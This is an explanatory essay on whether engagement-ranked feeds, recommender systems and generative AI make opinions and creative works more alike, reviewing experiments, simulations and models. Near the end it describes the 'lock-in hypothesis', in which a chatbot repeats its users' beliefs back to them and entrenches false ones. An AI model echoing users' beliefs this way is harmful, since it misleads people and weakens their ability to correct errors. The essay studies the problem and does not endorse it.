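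People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They also became more likely to follow conservative activists. Partisanship and affective polarization didn't change significantly.

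Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people had followed while it was on, whose posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched to it. This weakens the argument that people's own choices cause most of the narrowing, because the algorithm had influenced some of those choices.

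However, the 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed had chosen it. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the difference between the two groups' results, but people who opt out of an algorithm may also react to it differently. The conservative tilt may also be specific to X in 2023, and the experiment can't show that predicting engagement caused it.

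*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) calculates that a chronological feed would consistently make the political debate as a whole less segregated. This result describes the structure of the whole debate, while Gauthier and colleagues' figures describe the posts in individual feeds, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the narrower gap they report. The 2026 result also comes from a model of what would have happened, so it's weaker evidence about cause than a randomized experiment.

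### Weeks and years

| Study | Length | Beliefs and feelings | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | No significant change | Less time and activity |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | No measurable change | Fewer reactions to like-minded sources in total |
| Milli and colleagues | Snapshots over 2 weeks | Worse feelings about the other side just after reading | Not tested |
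| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Feelings shifted by 2 to 2.5 degrees | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | Party gap 1.5 degrees smaller | Small changes in time spent |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Opinions shifted when the algorithm came on | New accounts followed when it came on |

All six studies also recorded what people saw, which changed or differed much more than their attitudes did. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the 2020 experiments, calls political attitudes "very sticky" in the Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. He adds that people who find a feed less engaging may turn to cable TV or other websites, which could cancel out the change.

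A small effect over three months could stay small or become large over ten years. Suppose a feed moves an attitude by 0.03 standard deviations per quarter, well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues couldn't rule out. If every quarter adds the same amount and none of it fades, the total after ten years is 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. If half of the accumulated effect fades each quarter, the total never exceeds 0.06. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their experiment depended on how long people had been on Facebook, which is weak evidence against a large buildup. The lasting changes in whom people followed on X suggest the opposite.

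Like the Netflix test, longer experiments of this kind would still miss effects that reach both groups. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and reshared. Suppose users once discussed twenty proposals for fixing a housing shortage, and fifteen disappeared because posts about them got little reach. A person with a chronological feed would now see the same five proposals as everyone else, so comparing the two feeds would not reveal the loss.

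The outcomes also don't measure variety well. Affective polarization can fall because opposing camps become friendlier, without any new positions appearing. On X, a shift that many people would find objectionable made opinion more varied. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, anti-Zelensky sentiment was 33.4% without the algorithm and 40.9% with it. Counting just two positions, the effective number of opinions rose from 1.80 to 1.94 because the minority view became more common.

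None of this is evidence of harm. An experiment too short to detect slow narrowing would also miss slow widening, and some of the short-term results favor the algorithms. X's algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts, and Facebook's showed people less from untrustworthy sources, at least in late 2020. If the experiments that found no effect were too short to be conclusive, the same caution applies to those that found one. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings the day after a one-week change and don't know how long the shift lasted.

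## Are the works being made becoming more alike?

Ranking by predicted engagement may influence what people make as well as what they choose. Spotify counts a play after 30 seconds, so a musician earns as much from a two-minute song as from a six-minute one, and has a reason to write short songs with short intros. A studio that consults viewing data also has a reason to commission something like a recent success. Each decision may be sensible, but when hundreds of musicians and studios use the same data, their new works can become more alike.

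Cheaper production, by contrast, tends to make works more varied. In the invented market below, 60 of 100 listeners want style A, 30 want B and 10 want C, and new bands form as long as each can find enough listeners to cover its costs.

| | Bands playing A, B, C | Effective number of styles (1/HHI) |
|---|---|---|
| A band needs 20 listeners | 3, 1, 0 | 1.6 |
| A band needs 2 listeners | 30, 15, 5 | 2.2 |
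| A band needs 2 listeners, and ranking sends half of C's fans to A | 32, 15, 2 | 1.9 |

Ranking can reduce variety even if the market is still more varied than when recording was expensive, so a study that finds growing variety since the 1990s can't rule out that ranking narrows production. Joel Waldfogel, an economist who studies digitization, adds that nobody can reliably predict which works people will like. If one release in a hundred is excellent and record labels can't tell which in advance, tripling the number of releases triples the number of excellent ones.

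### When creators and users follow each other

*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models a platform whose recommendations change both what users like and what creators make. Each user and creator is represented by an arrow of length 1, and a small angle between two arrows means a good match. In each round, the platform recommends one creator to each user. A user who likes the work (an angle below 90°) turns towards the creator, and a user who dislikes it turns away. Creators turn towards users who liked their work and away from those who didn't.

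For example, suppose a user points at 0° and a creator at 60°. With the update rates in the team's simulations, the user turns to about 2° and the creator to about 55°, so they are moving toward the same direction. If the creator starts at 120° instead, the user turns to −2° and the creator to 125°, so they are moving toward opposite directions.

Lin and colleagues prove that, from almost any starting point, all users and creators eventually gather in one cluster or in two opposite ones, however many dimensions taste has. The theorem has four main conditions:

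- The software always has at least some minimum chance of recommending any creator to any user.
- Every recommendation that a user likes or dislikes changes the user's taste by at least some minimum amount.
- Users don't change too fast, and creators change at most half as fast as users.
- Creators respond only to whether users like or dislike their work, not to how much.

"Eventually" could be a very long time. The proof shows that some sequence of recommendations leads to the clusters, and that any sequence with a positive probability will occur if the process runs forever. But with 50 creators and 100 users, as in the simulations, it guarantees only that a single step of that sequence has a probability of at least about 1 in 10^257. The simulations are better evidence about speed. They polarized almost completely within 1,000 rounds under the standard settings, although those settings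 break two of the theorem's conditions.

In the model, showing everyone a few random items, a standard way to broaden feeds, leads to polarization because it satisfies the first condition. If the software recommends only each user's best matches, several separate clusters can last. The team measured polarization on a scale where 1 means that every two creators are either identical or opposite. It fell from 1.00 when the software could recommend any of the 50 creators to 0.50 when it chose among each user's ten best matches, and to 0.27 when it always chose the best one. But the variety of what each user received also fell, from 0.42 to zero. Narrow feeds kept creators different by giving them different audiences, much as villages stayed different when people copied only their neighbors.

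Knight found that some recommendation errors help listeners, but that model doesn't include creators who change their work in response. Lin and colleagues' result depends on creators seeking the average approval of whoever sees their work. A musician who can live on a thousand devoted fans needn't do that. It is also doubtful that someone who dislikes a jazz record moves towards the opposite of jazz, which is hard to define. When Lin and colleagues held some dimensions of users' tastes fixed, the system stayed more diverse, which may be one reason real platforms look less polarized than the theorem predicts.

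### Fifty years of songs

Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, analyzed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010. They gave each beat a code for the notes sounding on it and linked codes that followed one another. The most common codes hardly changed over the period, but the links between codes became sparser, leaving fewer routes from one to another. From 1965, the most common timbres (tone colors) became even more common. Typical loudness rose by about 9 decibels.

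Melodies and lyrics also became simpler. *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody based on U.S. charts* (Hamilton and Pearce, 2024) found that the complexity of hit melodies dropped suddenly around 1975, 1996 and 2000. *Song lyrics have become simpler and more repetitive* (Parada-Cabaleiro, Mayerl and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar change in lyrics over five decades.

Recommenders can't have started these trends. Hits in the United States had been getting shorter since the 1990s, and Spotify, with its 30-second rule, didn't arrive there until 2011. Recommenders could have sped the trends up, but data that end in 2010 can't show whether they did. Hamilton and Pearce's data run to 2023 and show no further sudden drop after 2000, but their method detects abrupt changes and could miss a slow decline.

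Simpler songs also aren't necessarily more alike. Two one-chord songs, for example, have no harmony in common if their chords differ. Parmer and Ahn (2019), in *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, used the same collection of recordings as Serrà's team and found that popular songs were no more alike in pitch and rhythm than 50 years earlier, though they had become more alike in loudness. Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of popular music*, studied about 17,000 recordings from the US charts of 1960 to 2010 and found no steady homogenization. Styles changed especially fast around 1964, 1983 and 1991.

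Charts are a poor sample of what musicians make. Parmer and Ahn found that hits cluster around medium complexity more than randomly chosen songs do, so the charts understate the range of music being recorded. US charts also miss changes elsewhere, which can include the loss of a musical system. *A computational study on outliers in world music* describes an analysis of 901 recordings from Central Africa in which the recent ones used Western-influenced scales.

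The apparent trend also depends on the starting year. *Who remembers the Beatles?* reports that an average of 6.1 different singles a year reached number one in the 1940s and 1950s, 11.3 between the 1960s and the 1990s, and 6.7 between the 1990s and 2015. Counting from 1965 would show the sharp decline but leave out the similarly large rise before it.

### More works, simpler hits

The growing number of songs may itself explain some of the simplification, because people with more new songs to choose from may favor those that are easy to take in. Varnum, Krems and colleagues (2021), in *Why are song lyrics becoming simpler?*, tested this on 14,661 songs from 1958 to 2016 and found that hit songs had simpler lyrics on average in years with more new songs. Digitization could therefore widen the range of music as a whole while making the hits simpler, even without recommender systems.

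*Decoding Musical Evolution Through Network Science* (2025) reports that newer genres are simpler and more homogeneous than classical music and jazz, and that classical music and jazz have themselves become simpler over time. It suggests that easier composition and highly connected online sharing contributed. They may have, but so much else changed over the same decades that the cause can't be identified from the trend alone.

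Close resemblances also become more common as the number of works grows. If ten songs lie at random points on a line of length 1, a typical song's nearest neighbor is about 0.05 away. With 1,000 songs, it is about 0.0005 away, yet the average distance between two randomly chosen songs is about 0.33 in both cases. A near-copy of almost any song is therefore easier to find now than in 1960, even if music as a whole is just as varied.

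The ten highest-grossing films of 2019 worldwide were all sequels, spin-offs, remakes or adaptations of comics. But the dates are a difficulty here too, because studios were relying on series such as James Bond decades before streaming. The 2019 films also earned that money in cinemas, where everyone chooses from the same short list. As with music charts, a list of the biggest earners shows little about the thousands of cheaper films released in the same year.

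### Lighthouses and cathedrals

Generative AI affects production more directly than recommenders do, because it makes new works. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, 2025) tested what happens when such systems work from one another's output. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, made a picture from a sentence. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the generator made a new picture from that description. The team started with 100 deliberately varied sentences and ran each through the loop for 100 rounds at each of seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs.

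One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents for a fragile peace deal, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. The other runs also drifted towards stock-photo subjects such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. The team calls the result "visual elevator music". Increasing the randomness made the pictures vary more from round to round, but the runs still ended with the same kinds of subjects.

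The convergence also occurred with other pairs of models, and the describing model affected the drift far more than the image generator did. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that similar loops settled quickly, and successive images were generally very much alike from the second round on.

Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, but the same method found 14 to 20 groups when they analyzed each level of randomness separately. A whole collection can't contain fewer motifs than one of its parts, so 12 is only a rough count. Some of the groups are also broad, such as "natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting". The 50-word limit forces the describing model to leave out detail in every round. People who retell a story in a chain also simplify it towards what they expect, as the psychologist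 Frederic Bartlett showed in 1932, and Hintze's experiment had no human chains for comparison.

Few people use AI this way, but *AI-induced cultural stagnation is no longer speculation*, an essay by a computer scientist republished in The News Minute, argues that the loop shows what these systems preserve when nobody intervenes. It notes that the pictures converged without any retraining on AI-made images, which critics had seen as the main danger. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but the experiment doesn't support the headline, because a closed loop between two models can't show what is happening in a culture where people choose, edit and reject images.

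Newer image models also repeat certain motifs. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 illustrate "marriage" three times, and wedding rings and hearts kept recurring. The model's images of "freedom" kept showing open arms or released birds. Other models produced different images for the same words, so these motifs aren't inevitable, but a few examples can't show how common this repetition is.

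### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

| Compared with people writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
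|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (such as suitability for publication) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the group (0–100 scale) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The writers who scored as least creative on a separate word test gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. Stories by people working alone spanned only about 8 points on the similarity scale, so the rise in similarity, though small in points, is around a tenth of that range.

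Stories can seem more novel while becoming more alike because readers judge each story against what they expect. If GPT-4 suggests the same twist to 50 writers, a reader of one story will be surprised, and only someone who reads several will notice the repetition. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma because each writer benefits from using the AI, but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

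Other kinds of writing show similar effects. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which argumentative essays that people wrote with an AI model were less diverse. It also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. Uniform wording is a smaller loss than uniform ideas, and a study that measures only the similarity of texts may not distinguish the two.

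*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most of these experiments leave a person in charge and let AI make suggestions. They are therefore weaker evidence about works that AI writes mostly by itself.

### Would different chatbots help?

The stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment may have converged only because the writers got ideas from the same model, GPT-4. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this by giving three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven language models from different companies. Individually, the models were about as original as people, but their answers were much closer in meaning to one another than people's answers were.

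| Average distance between answers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Some of the gap in the first test comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett looked only at one-word uses, the gap shrank by half, to 0.708 versus 0.850.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to more than 70 models and 100 open-ended requests from real users. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers was about weaving.

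Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the similarity scores lack a proper baseline. Jiang's team compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be low. Answers to the same request can be similar even when their ideas differ, as two metaphors for time share a subject, a length and a tone. When Schaeffer's team compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above the 0.8 threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than Jiang's comparison suggested.

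Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of 750 answers from newer models compared time to a river, while the rest used many different, rarer metaphors. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are more repetitive than people.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids both problems by asking models for single words and comparing their answers with records of what people say. Asked to name a tree, 105 models said "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of people said it first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. When each model's most common answer counted as one vote, the effective number of answers per category was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The human data come from US undergraduates around 2004, and a broader population would probably vary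 more.

In one exception, the students' answers were more alike than the models', which shows the effect a shared background can have. When asked to name a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others.

It is less clear whether models are growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the test of unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on real users' requests. Part of the larger drop could come from changes in the length or format of the lists of uses, because the study compared whole lists. Parikh found no general trend after separating small models from large ones. Several companies'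 models became more conventional, while some of Anthropic's recent Claude models became less so.

### Approval instead of engagement

AI companies usually train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Predicted approval plays much the same role here as predicted engagement does in a feed, and neither accounts for what other people receive.

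A small average preference can become a large loss of variety. The training normally includes a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behavior. The ideal result is then

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model compares time to a river 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 20%, and the predicted scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the shares become 92%, 7% and less than 1%. Raters may only slightly prefer the river, but the model now uses it almost every time.

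A recommender can send a metal fan and a folk fan to different bands, whereas a chatbot trained on average approval gives both the same generally liked answer unless it knows something about them. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that models trained to predict approval did worse where people's preferences differed. Raters can weigh an answer's quality more carefully than someone who clicks on a headline, but they judge one request at a time and can't tell that millions of other people are getting the same metaphor. Engagement ranking discourages repetition at least somewhat, because bored users can leave a feed.

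However, approval may not be the main cause of the convergence. Parikh tested open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% when the model learned to imitate example answers. It rose only to 58% after training on preferences and was 57% after a final stage of training on rewards. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. But even before it learned to imitate examples, the model ranked the common answer above its main alternatives in 68% of categories, so it had already learned this preference from human text. Parikh also cites research that used a different measure and traced the loss of variety to preference training instead.

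### Can people get the variety back?

A model that usually says "oak" has also learned the names of hundreds of other trees, so users may only need to reword their requests to get more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the measured variety of the answers. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance.

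Other attempts also had only partial success. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score, which closed about two-fifths of the gap with people. In an earlier round of Parikh's study, asking 44 models for "an unusual fruit" instead of "a fruit" raised the number of different answers from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were "durian", which replaced the previous favorite.

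These tests probably understate the variety in everyday use, because they give every model the same request. People who ask for a birthday poem usually add a name, a few memories and a joke that only the family understands. Specialized models could also add variety. Parikh found that other models were about half as likely, on average, to produce the answers of models tuned to play characters as they were to produce those of the leading US companies' models. For some of the character models, most of this difference disappeared when they had to give their single most probable answer.

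AI can also combine genres that people usually keep apart. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that stories for which AI did the most creative work mixed an average of 4.07 genres, compared with 3.45 for stories written without AI. But with more AI involvement, the stories also shifted towards fantasy, crime and science fiction and drew less on personal experience. Each story can become more varied while the whole collection becomes less varied, as with the four users who all moved to the same two items.

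The effect on culture also depends on whether AI works add to human ones or replace them. If 300 near-identical AI stories are added to 100 very different human ones, all 100 are still available, but a reader who picks two stories at random has a 56% chance of getting near-copies. Good ranking can place the copies where readers rarely see them, and on Deezer the influx of AI tracks has hardly changed what people play. But if the 100 writers start from the same few AI ideas, some of the different stories never get written, so no recommender can show them to readers.

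## How much variety does the correction of factual error need?

Losing some kinds of story makes a culture poorer, but it doesn't make anyone's beliefs false. Critics of engagement ranking also argue that a society corrects fewer of its mistakes when fewer beliefs are in circulation. The simplest reason to expect this is that people can't switch to a better belief if they never come across it.

Suppose a share x of a population holds the better of two beliefs, and each of these people attracts 1 + s times as many copiers as someone with the worse belief. In one round, the better belief's share grows by

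s·x(1 − x) / (1 + s·x)

With s = 0.1, the better belief's share rises in one round by 0.024 from 0.5, by about 0.0001 from 0.001, and not at all from 0. The term x(1 − x) is half the chance that two people picked at random disagree, so correction is close to its fastest when opinion is evenly split. A better belief that starts with 0.1% of the population takes 73 rounds to reach half and another 48 to reach 99%.

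### Twenty people or a quarter of the population

The formula describes averages, but a better belief can still die out by chance when few people hold it. Suppose the number of people who copy each holder varies randomly around an average of 1.1, a 10% advantage. A belief with one holder then dies out about 82% of the time, and a belief with 20 holders about 2% of the time. With a 1% advantage, it takes about 200 holders to make the risk that small.

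These numbers are the same for a large town and a large country. A society may therefore need little variety to correct a mistake, as long as that variety includes the right answer. It needs more when the right answer is only slightly more convincing than the wrong one, or when people mostly copy a few prominent individuals, which lowers the effective population size.

Conformity raises the requirement much further. If people conform with a strength of f = 1.1 and also favor the better belief by 10%, each round raises the odds of that belief to the power 1.1 and then increases them by 10%. The belief spreads only if more than about 28% of people already hold it. That can mean millions of people in a country but only three in a laboratory of ten, so a better belief might win in a small group first and spread from there.

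None of this helps if s is negative, because the same formula then takes the better belief towards zero. Even when readers judge well, s can be negative if a ranking shows them an engaging falsehood much more often than the accurate account.

### Doctors who hear from two neighbors

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to show that a community of scientists is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

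*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains the model with doctors who choose between two drugs. The old drug works for 50% of patients and the new one for 50.1%. The doctors know the old drug's success rate but think the new drug's could be either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from.

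Suppose a doctor is 53% confident that a new drug is better than the old one, and then sees it cure 480 of her 1,000 patients. Her confidence falls to 49%, so she goes back to the old drug and produces no more evidence about the new one. The new drug is in fact better, but results at least this bad still turn up about 10% of the time. If all her colleagues see the same result, those who were about as confident as she was switch too. Once everyone has switched, nobody can discover the mistake.

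In a ring, where each doctor hears from only two neighbors, a bad result reaches fewer people at once, so other doctors keep prescribing the new drug and may collect better results. A community of ten doctors settles on the better drug about 97% of the time in a ring and 89% when everyone hears from everyone.

Zollman later called the useful kind of disagreement transient diversity, meaning that it lasts long enough for researchers to test the alternatives properly. His historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, a large study found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s and were right.

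### How narrow is the effect?

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with other settings and found that the advantage of sparse networks, which they call the Zollman effect, often disappears. With six doctors and a new drug that works for 51% of patients, the ring was more reliable by only about 2 percentage points, and at 53% there was effectively no difference. With 100 doctors and the original tiny gap between the drugs, fully connected communities found the better drug 99.12% of the time and rings 100% of the time, but the connected communities took 20 rounds on average and the rings took 1,977.

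The effect is therefore large only when the options are nearly equal, the researchers are few and each round brings little data. These are also the conditions in which a better belief needs more holders to survive. When the evidence is clear, researchers in almost any network reach the right answer, and isolating them only delays it.

Other changes to the model reverse the effect. Rosenstock and colleagues describe two versions in which well-connected communities did better, one where researchers sometimes test the option they think is worse and another where some participants push a conclusion regardless of the evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues reject "share less" as general advice because nobody can know how large the gap between two theories is before doing the research meant to find that out. They recommend collecting more data or having researchers keep testing options that look worse.

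Even in their own simulations, a community needed transient diversity, some period of disagreement, to avoid dropping a good theory too early. But Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the mechanisms that sustain this disagreement can do harm when they keep scientists from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

### Two paths to a remedy

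Zollman's doctors only have to choose between two known options. Many discoveries instead require people to combine ideas that developed separately, and some experimental evidence favors limited contact in these cases.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, had players mix ingredients three at a time to make a remedy for a virus. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. A1 led to A2 and A3, and B1 led to B2 and B3. To go further, players needed both A3 and B3. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students from the University of Montpellier played in groups of six.

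In fully connected groups, players saw everyone's remedies after each of the 72 trials. In partly connected groups, they worked in three pairs, and from trial 36 on, individual players occasionally visited another pair.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

These percentages correspond to 12 groups of each kind, so in the last row seven of the partly connected groups succeeded and none of the others did. If contact made no difference, the chance of all seven successes being in partly connected groups would be about 0.2%.

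The fully connected groups were ahead at first. Players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials, so the whole group soon followed one path. The refined remedies on that path then scored better than anything a beginner could make on the other, so nobody had a reason to start over. These groups made their best remedy after only 35 trials on average.

But isolation didn't guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to take the same path, so visitors had nothing new to bring. Derex and Boyd also warn that copying was unusually easy in their game. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups can forget skills, so too little contact is also harmful.

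### Why a similar experiment found the opposite

In an experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, players searched a map for the most rewarding spot, and better-connected groups won. Derex and Boyd explain that any spot on that map was one move away from any other, so a group stuck on a mediocre spot could leave it with a single lucky move. In the remedy game, a player on path A had to go through several low-scoring steps before path B gave better results. A factual mistake can resemble either case. Fixing a wrong date in an encyclopedia takes one correction, while replacing a theory of disease may take new instruments, new concepts and years of poor early results.

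How people copy each other also matters. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* reproduces both kinds of result in simulations by changing how people copy. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better when members follow the most common solution, while sparser ones do better when members copy the most successful person. Conformity destroys variety, so the first result may seem surprising. A likely explanation is that no solution is common at the start, so conformists keep working on their own for longer than people who copy the leader.

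People collaborate with their contacts as well as copying them. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), groups whose members only copied one another often did worse than individuals working alone. When members mostly pooled their skills to find new solutions, well-connected groups did best. A feed that shows people finished answers is closer to copying, while a discussion in which they work on a problem together is closer to collaboration.

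More realistic work gives some support to limited contact. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 data science competitions and found that groups whose networks spread information less efficiently consistently discovered better solutions. But *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* reports that the best network structure under some conditions can be the worst under others.

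Groups can also preserve alternatives without isolating any of their members. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists communication errors and people's reluctance to change their behavior among the things that delay agreement. In the simulations of *better than best epistemic landscapes and diversity of practice in science*, groups whose members adopted any better solution at random could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one. The order in which people meet can also delay agreement. Segovia Martín, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants*, simulated groups in which everyone eventually met everyone else. The groups took longer to agree when their members first mixed within smaller subgroups.

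### Does diversity beat ability?

A well-known 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page seems to support variety more generally. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers will do better than a group of the best individual ones. The best solvers in a very large pool are copies of the single best type, so they all get stuck at the same point. A large enough random group includes someone who can continue from there.

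The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has little mathematical content and can't support the social conclusions people draw from it. One of its conditions is that for any imperfect solution, the pool includes a solver who can improve it. It follows almost immediately that a group containing every type of solver will succeed. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adding variety at random helps. It does illustrate that ten experts with the same blind spot are little better than one, though a more varied group could still lack the skill it needs.

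### A recommender that knows what works

A recommender can connect people who would never have met, which might give it the same drawbacks as a dense network. But Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2025), in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, found that a recommender can help if people don't use it for everything.

In the model, 100 simulated people build up skills level by level. Each person can use up to 1,000 units of effort. Trying to invent the next skill takes 10 units, copying it from the most successful neighbor takes 5, and getting it from an algorithm takes 1. The algorithm has data on every skill that anyone has invented and how useful each one is, and it recommends the most useful skill at the level the person needs next. About half of all inventions are worthless, and a few are extremely useful.

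The more people relied on the algorithm, the higher the level they reached, but their skills were most useful when they mixed algorithmic and social learning. Usefulness peaked when people had one neighbor on average and turned to the algorithm in about 70% of rounds. With more neighbors, it peaked at a lower reliance on the algorithm. As reliance approached 100%, the number of different skills fell sharply. People who successfully copy a skill don't try to invent one in that round. If someone finds a skill worth 2 and the algorithm immediately passes it to everyone else, few people will look for the alternative worth 50.

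When people used the algorithm a lot, copying a random neighbor instead of the most successful one could even make the population better off. A random neighbor was rarely far enough ahead to copy, so people invented more. This added variety, and the algorithm then spread the best inventions.

This result is encouraging for recommenders, but the algorithm ranks skills by usefulness, not by predicted engagement. Suppose three skills at one level are worth 2, 10 and 50. Ranking by usefulness gives everyone the 50. If engagement is unrelated to usefulness, each skill is equally likely to come first, and the average value is 20.7, the same as choosing at random. People would also stop inventing, as they do when skills are ranked by usefulness, and would no longer see the other two skills for comparison. Real engagement is probably somewhere between useless and perfect as a guide to quality, and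 the model doesn't show how good a guide it must be. The model also leaves out combinations of skills from different paths, which produced the benefit in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

Software can also supply alternatives itself, but people have to recognize their value. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, asked 177 people to find the most profitable route through a small network. The players were arranged in chains of eight, and each saw the previous player's route. People tended to avoid routes that began with a large loss, even when a larger gain followed. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm with the opposite tendency.

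The next player after the algorithm scored higher, but the improvement soon disappeared because later players copied the unfamiliar moves less accurately. They didn't know whether a person or a machine had played before them, so distrust of machines can't explain the loss. The better route was available, but its advantage in copying was too small for it to persist.

### Counting the same evidence twice

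Even when nobody suppresses an alternative, people may reject it because they overestimate how much evidence supports the popular view. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, gives the example of a bag that contains either more red marbles or more blue ones. Each person in turn draws three marbles in private, then tells the group which color they think is more common.

If the first person says "red", that person must have drawn at least two reds. Someone who then draws two blues and one red has good reason to say "red" too, because the two people's combined draws either tie or favor red. Later listeners hear more and more people say "red" but learn almost nothing about what those people drew. Economists call this an information cascade. A cascade can lead entirely rational people to the wrong answer, even if their combined draws would have pointed to the right one.

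In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots can create a similar problem on a much larger scale. A chatbot learns its users' beliefs and repeats them. Users treat its answer as independent confirmation, become more confident and pass that confidence back to the chatbot. Qiu and colleagues predict that the population will eventually reach lock-in, a state in which a false belief is dominant and very hard to dislodge.

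Their model has N members, one chatbot and N − 1 users, who all estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each user makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and combines it with the chatbot's answer. The chatbot gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's answer a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 counts the other side's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 counts a tenth of it.

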